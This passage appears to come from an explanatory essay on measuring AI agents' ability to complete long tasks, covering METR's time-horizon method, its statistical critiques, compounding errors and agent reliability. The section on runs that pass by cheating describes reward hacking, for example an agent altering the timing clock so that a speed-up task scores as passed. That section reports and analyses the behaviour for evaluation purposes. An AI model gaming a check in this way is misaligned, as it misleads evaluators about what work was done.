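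Persistence may be part of what makes agents capable. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* introduces simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability and compares the results with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95, and three other tests correlated at above 0.8. If adaptability enables long work, that supports Soares's picture of a system that finishes because it can get round obstacles. But correlations this high would also appear if all the tests measured general ability, since better models tend to do better on most tests.

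Other researchers test whether a system keeps its goal under pressure. Lassiter and Bent describe the Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who based their idea of intention on American case law and philosophy. The test's purpose score depends on whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous and when someone tries to divert it. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect reaches only the second-lowest level. Christiano's prompted model could score poorly on this test, but a user might prefer that, because being easy to redirect also makes a system controllable.

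In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a system pursues a goal. A system may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it, and a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in fully visible grids. Its choices got worse as the grids became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

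The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). These results suggest that the model was drawn to keys as well as to the goal, although an observer who saw only the locked-door runs would credit it with a single clear goal.

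Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly fitted this map even when the map was wrong, so some moves that looked aimless were reasonable given that map. After the model reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less information about the wider map and more about the next move. These results come from one small model in a toy world where nothing is hidden, and finding a plan inside a model doesn't prove that the plan causes its actions.

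In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that behavioural and internal methods both rest on assumptions about what counts as a goal, and that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. The key in the grid makes this argument hard to dismiss, because one observer could describe the model as pursuing the goal square and getting distracted, while another could describe it as pursuing two things at once. A tester can choose between these descriptions by moving the key further away and seeing how large a detour the model will make, but must first decide that a key could be one of the model's goals.

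## Measuring task length by human working time

Researchers can measure the length of tasks a system completes even if they haven't settled whether it has a goal. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a stated probability. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, developed the measure, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted a single scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). Individual benchmarks rarely provide one, because models go from failing nearly all of a test to passing nearly all of it within a few years.

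### From timed people to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score. The first suite had 170 tasks, 66 of which were single steps in software work that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as choosing the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the rest came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

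METR then timed skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is four hours and forty minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one slow worker than the average does, and it suits a scale on which every doubling counts equally. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

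Next, they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a score instead of a pass or fail, they set the pass mark at human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours of work.

Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

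Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task and t is the task's human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β take the values that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

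Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A four-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(−0.6), or 35%. The chance is 23% for an eight-hour task, 65% for a one-hour task and 77% for a half-hour task. At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes.

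That is typical of the models in the first study, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. But the ratio varies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter. Opus 4.5 therefore set a record for task length at 50% reliability, but was about level with older models at 80%.

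The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. METR does publish 80% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that these doubled about as fast as the 50% horizons (every 204 days, compared with 207), so the growth isn't a result of choosing a low bar. Still, nobody has shown that the same holds at 99%. On the example curve above, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. To measure it directly, METR would need many more very short tasks, and almost none of them could be faulty, since an agent can't score 99% on a suite in which one task in fifty is impossible.

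An AI system with a 50% horizon of a given length may also succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI system. A user who knows which kind of task they have can predict the result much better than they could from the curve.

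### The growth of horizons and of the suites

In the first study, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a suite with hard ones will lower every model's horizon together and leave the trend mostly unchanged.

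In 12 of a sample of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Soares's argument from obstacles would lead us to expect this kind of adaptation in systems that can do longer tasks. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the results suggest that an agent can become better at getting round obstacles without becoming more persistent.

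In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and some were easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes on both versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

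| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The models hadn't changed, but the estimates for older ones fell and those for newer ones rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

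Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. Task length must double about five times to go from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. If each doubling takes 89 days, that takes a little over 14 months. If each takes 196 days, METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, it takes 32 months.

METR also moved its tests to different software, which showed how much the scaffold affects the results. On the same set of older tasks, o3's measured task length fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR compared five models and found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with the old software. These differences are small compared with those between generations of models.

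Newer models soon approached the limit of what the task suite could measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended work that calls for judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom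 America gives the doubling time of the earlier plot as four months, close to METR's January figure for models released since 2023.

Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what can be measured, but timing people on them takes many hours. If three people each attempted 31 eight-hour tasks, the work would take 744 hours. If each task took a working month, the total would be about 15,500 hours, around six times the total for the first study. Researchers may therefore be tempted to estimate the times instead.

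### Whose working time counts

The people METR hires are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. But they lack the background that an employee would have for the same task. METR therefore thinks its human times probably overestimate how long a professional needs in an ordinary job, and it compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers.

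The time a task takes can depend heavily on how familiar the person is with the work. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If these ratios held more widely, a two-hour horizon would cover work that a maintainer does in 7 to 24 minutes. The kiosk estimate of 16 hours assumed a practised shopkeeper, and someone who had never run a shop might need 80 hours for the same month.

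Leaving out failed attempts also distorts task lengths. Of the 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and only those count towards a task's length. If two people solve a problem in six hours and three others give up after ten, it is recorded as a six-hour task, though a typical professional would need longer or never finish. This makes some hard tasks look too short, whereas the lack of background makes tasks look too long, and the two errors may not cancel out.

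In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues more harshly that the results rest on an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is unusual, but how much that matters depends on whether the claim is about the length of the horizons or how fast they grow. If METR's workers were twice as fast as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be half as long as they should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task, which is possible because knowing a project well may save more time on a large change than on a small one.

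Results on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, show that such distortions may matter in practice. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Measured with these times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be too low, particularly for the easier problems. Underestimating the easier problems widens the range of task lengths, so the same improvement counts as more doublings.

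### What breaks the measure at the upper end

METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that with so much noise the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

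Marcus thinks Mythos didn't break the graph, because METR's tasks still leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% reliability. He is right that an 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has more. But at 95% there are again too few tasks, and Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't measure horizons confidently at that level.

METR is also least sure of the human times for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The confidence intervals don't fully reflect this uncertainty, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve. If METR had overestimated the human time for every long task by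 half, the interval would move up but would be no wider in relative terms.

Even errors that average out to zero distort the horizons, because they flatten the curve. Some tasks that METR rates as long are really short, so agents pass them more often than they should, and some that it rates as short are really long, so agents pass them less often than they should. For example, a model that succeeds on two-thirds of two-hour tasks and has a true slope of 0.6 has a 50% horizon of about 4.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes. If errors in the human times flatten the slope to 0.4 while the two-hour result stays the same, the fitted 50% horizon rises to 6.6 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 36 minutes.

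METR (2026) examined this and other modelling choices in March. One approach suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. It also tried excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, because developers could have used them in training. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% because the excluded tasks included RE-Bench, on which it had scored highly. METR thinks those scores were legitimate, which suggests that removing a small set of sound tasks can substantially change a model's estimated horizon.

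### How much the curve contributes

The logistic curve is an assumption. It comes from item response theory, a method used in educational testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans. This gives a result in hours, which is much easier to interpret than a score on an abstract scale, but it assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

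*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that human working time tracks task difficulty fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling a task's length from five minutes to ten may therefore increase its difficulty by a different amount than doubling it from one hour to two. The reanalysis reproduces METR's chart using a curve with the same slope for every model. That assumption makes the estimates more stable, but it makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons identical for all models, so the curve can't represent the large gap that METR first reported for Opus 4.5.

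The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Suppose the suite has ten tasks between one and two hours, ten between two and four, and so on. A model that solves ten more tasks than its predecessor then gains roughly one doubling, whether it started at one hour or at eight, so a steady increase in the number of tasks solved becomes exponential growth in hours. This is a good reason not to treat the smoothness of the line as a discovery. But the curve can't explain why successive models kept solving more tasks at a fairly steady pace. Part of the reason, according to the post, is that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task METR uses. If so, the trend describes progress on the work that developers have concentrated on, and models may improve more slowly at other work.

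### Runs that pass by cheating

An agent can also pass a task by reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the intended work. For example, an agent asked to speed up the trading program might alter the clock that measures its speed. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. These decisions matter most for long tasks, because there are few long tasks.

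Consider ten runs on eight-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three fail and three pass by cheating. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%. If they leave out those three runs, it is four out of seven, or 57%, and if they accept them, it is 70%. With a slope of 0.6 and no other data, the 50% horizon would be 5 hours, 11 hours or 21 hours. (These figures are invented, and a full suite would dampen the differences.)

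Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated makes an assumption about what the agent could have done. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have done the work, though it may not have tried. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the other runs, which is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. A criterion that requires a good result has to count cheating as failure, but the time horizon then partly measures whether the agent accepted the task as intended, as well as how long a task it can do.

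### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A time horizon is a human time, not a run time, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a system can run for 12 hours unattended. METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR also wouldn't count a month of simple, separate jobs in the kiosk as one long task, because it requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that doesn't split easily into independent pieces. (Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) asks whether a constant risk of failure per minute could explain why success falls with length.)

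A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer to other work. On the example curve with a two-hour horizon, a 16-hour task has a 14% chance of success, but those odds can't be assumed for the kiosk system. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do a day's work in a software job, or some fixed share of it. Most jobs involve other people, and METR's tasks don't include working with a person over several exchanges. A one-year horizon would therefore leave open whether a system could do a year-long project alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on tasks METR rated as messier.

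Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each October figure is placed at the middle of its time range, a logistic curve through the two would cross 50% at a little over two hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite eight months earlier. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

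In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, but he extrapolated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad index of AI ability.

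Part of the gap may come from whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. If the companies' figures refer to their own experienced staff, dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three or four. That is still large, but unclear instructions, missing context and stricter judgement of the results could plausibly explain it. If the gap is growing, as Naam claims, the problem for the criterion is more serious, because a fixed conversion from benchmark hours to hours of real work would soon be out of date. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about what the difference means.

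## Whether a long task demands more than many short ones

An AI system may fail long tasks simply because they contain more steps, each with a small chance of error. If so, a longer time horizon shows that the system has become more reliable, but it isn't evidence of better planning or persistence. But if earlier events make later steps harder, a long task tests abilities that short tasks don't.

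### How small errors add up

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance is about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this calculation to find how many steps a system can complete with a given chance of success:

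H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, its chance of completing a task falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that takes about 138 steps. This gain of half a percentage point doubles the length of task the system can do, though it would look like stagnation on a benchmark of single steps. Sinha and colleagues show that task length can grow exponentially even while the gains per step shrink. The growth that METR measured could therefore come from steady improvements in accuracy per step, without any new ability to handle long tasks.

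The kiosk system takes 1,200 steps in a month. If every error were fatal, it would need to make fewer than one error in about 1,700 steps to have an even chance of finishing. Few shopkeeping errors are that serious. For example, ordering peanuts instead of crisps costs a few dollars and can be corrected in the next order. The calculation is still a useful baseline because it shows what to expect if length only adds chances to fail.

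### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies the same reasoning to human time. Ord supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

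In Ord's model, an hour of work carries the same risk of failure whether one counts it as a single 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. A long task therefore demands as much as a series of short ones of the same total length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's if the two days' work is equally hard.

Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one free parameter instead of two, though he didn't run a formal comparison. The choice matters most for long tasks. If an agent with a two-hour horizon attempts a 16-hour task, Ord's curve gives a 0.4% chance of success, while the logistic curve in the earlier example gives 14%.

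Success among the people METR timed fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the group probably included people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

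### Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons

The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original task suite fit a constant failure rate badly. Given the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts 94% success, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit the formula much better, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

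Part of the mismatch may be noise, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20. Opus 4.5 may also have become less likely to fail as a task went on, for example because it made most of its mistakes while working out what the task required. But the same numbers can arise when the failure rate is constant within each task, if some tasks are harder per minute than others. The table shows an invented suite of this kind.

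| Tasks | Share of suite | Half-life | Success at 27 minutes | Success at 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 20 minutes | 39% | Almost 0% |
| Easy | 70% | 10 hours | 97% | 72% |
| All | 100% | | 80% | 50% |

The averages match both of Opus 4.5's horizons. Nearly all the long tasks the agent passes are easy, so its failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

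In early 2026, two analyses nevertheless concluded that failure rates fall during a task. Fergus Hamilton fitted curves with an extra parameter, which equals one if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls. He got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis that the rate is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the data couldn't show a falling rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curves. Zhao proves that whenever METR's logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within tasks could be rising, constant or falling. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is about 0.09, so its two horizons can't show which of these is true.

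Repeated runs provide more information about whether a long task demands more than several short ones. If the failure rate is constant within each task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the chance is lower for the two-hour run.

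Zhao made this kind of comparison with METR's public data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five leading models in the original release, the results pointed to a rising rate. Most of the leading models in Time Horizon 1.1 showed the same pattern, but the pattern was no longer clear for any of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. METR also never runs the same task at two lengths, so the apparent rise could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute from the start. To test this, researchers would need to run the same task repeatedly and stop it at different points.

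### Comparing a long task with its own parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. In its example, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds on each with 80% probability when it attempts them separately. If the risk of failure simply compounds, the agent should complete all four 0.8^4, or 41%, of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the gap needs another explanation. The paper calls the natural logarithm of the ratio of expected to actual success rates, here ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41, the horizon residual.

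A tester could do this with the kiosk by running each week separately, starting with the stockroom and accounts in order, and comparing the results with those of whole months. If whole months went worse than expected from the separate weeks, the cause might be the system's own earlier bad orders or the buildup of old emails. Whole months might also go better than expected, for example because the system learned in week two that salted liquorice doesn't sell.

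This works only if the separate weeks match the real ones. If the fourth week of the whole month includes a dispute with the bank that the separate fourth week doesn't, the month is harder for a reason unrelated to its length. Handing the system accurate accounts each Monday also gives it information it would otherwise have to keep track of itself. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable ways of dividing the same task could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case no firm conclusion follows.

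They ran no experiments but cite benchmarks that come close. ChainSWE has 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when starting from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Compounding alone can't explain the drop, because the benchmark scores each bug separately instead of requiring the whole chain to succeed. Of 663 failures on later bugs in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code. At least in this kind of work, an agent's earlier changes can make its later tasks harder.

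The SWE-Milestone benchmark seems to show an even larger effect. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a software project, but the best score for continuous work on the project was 38.03%. Peng and colleagues caution that the drop isn't yet a residual, because nobody has used the separate scores to predict the continuous one. Some of the drop may therefore be ordinary compounding.

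A task can also have many stages that don't depend on one another. If an agent renames a hundred unrelated files, a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. Changing a database's structure, then the code that stores the data, then the programs that use the data takes fewer stages, but each builds on the one before. Both jobs might take a person a day, but only the database job tests whether an agent can work with the consequences of its earlier actions.

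### Lengthening a task on purpose

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks into one. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed click didn't make a task count as longer. Buying headphones for under $200 online, for example, takes eight actions. The benchmark covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, with more than 3,100 recorded runs.

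GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet mostly still succeeded when tasks were made slightly longer, but beyond a certain point their success rates collapsed. This happened very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks, while success on robot tasks was low almost from the start. If every subtask had the same 90% chance of success, the chance of completing one, two, three or four in a row would be 90%, 81%, 73% and 66%, with the largest drop first. Mixing easy and hard tasks doesn't change this, because an average of such curves also falls fastest at the start. A period of steady success followed by a collapse therefore suggests that later parts are harder than earlier ones. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test the added parts separately, so these may have been harder even as standalone tasks.

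The researchers also used a language model to sort failed runs by cause into seven categories, including planning errors, forgetting an instruction, and building on an earlier mistake. Planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks got longer. In one example, an agent shopping online filters for new products, but after a long search it adds a refurbished one to the basket, even though the instruction to buy a new one is still in the text it can read.

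Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs agreed moderately well (κ = 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The language model's labels agreed more closely with one human's (κ = 0.84). Agreement on the labels doesn't show what caused a failure, because a run can have several labels and an agent that forgot an instruction might have failed anyway.

### When errors lead to more errors

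The best-controlled evidence comes from a simple task that requires no planning. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model had the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it only had to keep repeating the same step.

All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The model's accuracy on individual turns fell as the task continued, which might have been because the conversation grew longer or because its own mistakes were accumulating in it.

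To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were almost perfect, so length itself had little effect on their accuracy. They made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and a conversation full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

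Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the conversation also helped, but asking models to check their work didn't reliably help. Many current agents use reasoning models, so they may mostly avoid this problem. But mistakes can also persist outside the conversation. Deleting old emails from the kiosk system's context won't remove 400 unwanted cans from the stockroom, and resetting the conversation won't repair the code in ChainSWE.

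In a separate test with all the words in one message, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task requires no planning, so one system can have a much longer horizon than another entirely because it executes better.

### Recovery, memory and bad plans

The calculation that gave 37% assumed that every error was fatal. If the system instead repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do any damage, the chance of a fatal error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 90%. A system that never repairs an error but makes only a tenth as many would do equally well and have the same time horizon, but only the system that repairs its errors steers past obstacles in the way Soares describes. A tester could distinguish them by introducing the same error into both systems'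 work and seeing whether each one repairs it.

Losing track of the situation affects the calculation differently, because one wrong fact can cause many errors. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the kiosk system makes no mistakes for 100 steps. In the tenth, it records forty cans of cola instead of four, and as a result gets one step in ten wrong. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but 90% of its runs are flawless, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Predicting success on a long task therefore requires knowing whether errors cluster, as well as the average accuracy per step.

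When a task's text becomes too long for the model to read at once, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, which may lose some facts. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 large software projects, in which none of the 71 runs that used such summaries passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. However, runs that were already going badly may simply have lasted long enough to need a summary.

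If the plan is wrong, carrying out each step perfectly won't help. A system that picks a workable plan 60% of the time and never changes it can't succeed more than 60% of the time. If it recognises half of its bad plans early enough to choose again with the same odds, the limit rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 72%. In a series of unrelated short tasks, a bad plan spoils only one task, but in a long task it can spoil everything that follows. It can also make recovery impossible, as when an agent described by Wang and colleagues deletes a database's backup before it has finished transferring the data.

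### Reliability and average accuracy

Long tasks often require a system to do the same thing correctly many times. If the kiosk system gets its daily stock check right on 95% of days, it has only a 21% chance of going thirty days without a mistake. An average score over many different tasks doesn't show this, because it doesn't separate tasks the system always passes from those it passes only sometimes.

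Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

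One of their measures, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that passed. A task scores 1 if the model passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. Outcome consistency stayed low even for recent models, which often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

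The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Over about two years of model releases, this score improved much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. This matters for a criterion based on long tasks because a system may solve harder problems than its predecessor without being much better at solving the same problem thirty days in a row.

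The models coped well with failing tools, but this is weak evidence that they can recover from setbacks. In the published description of the test, the software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error. With the stated probabilities, a fault affects 20% of calls, but only about 2% of calls end in an error that the model has to handle. The tasks were also short, with time limits of ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues didn't measure how well the models recover when they discover a mistake days after making it.

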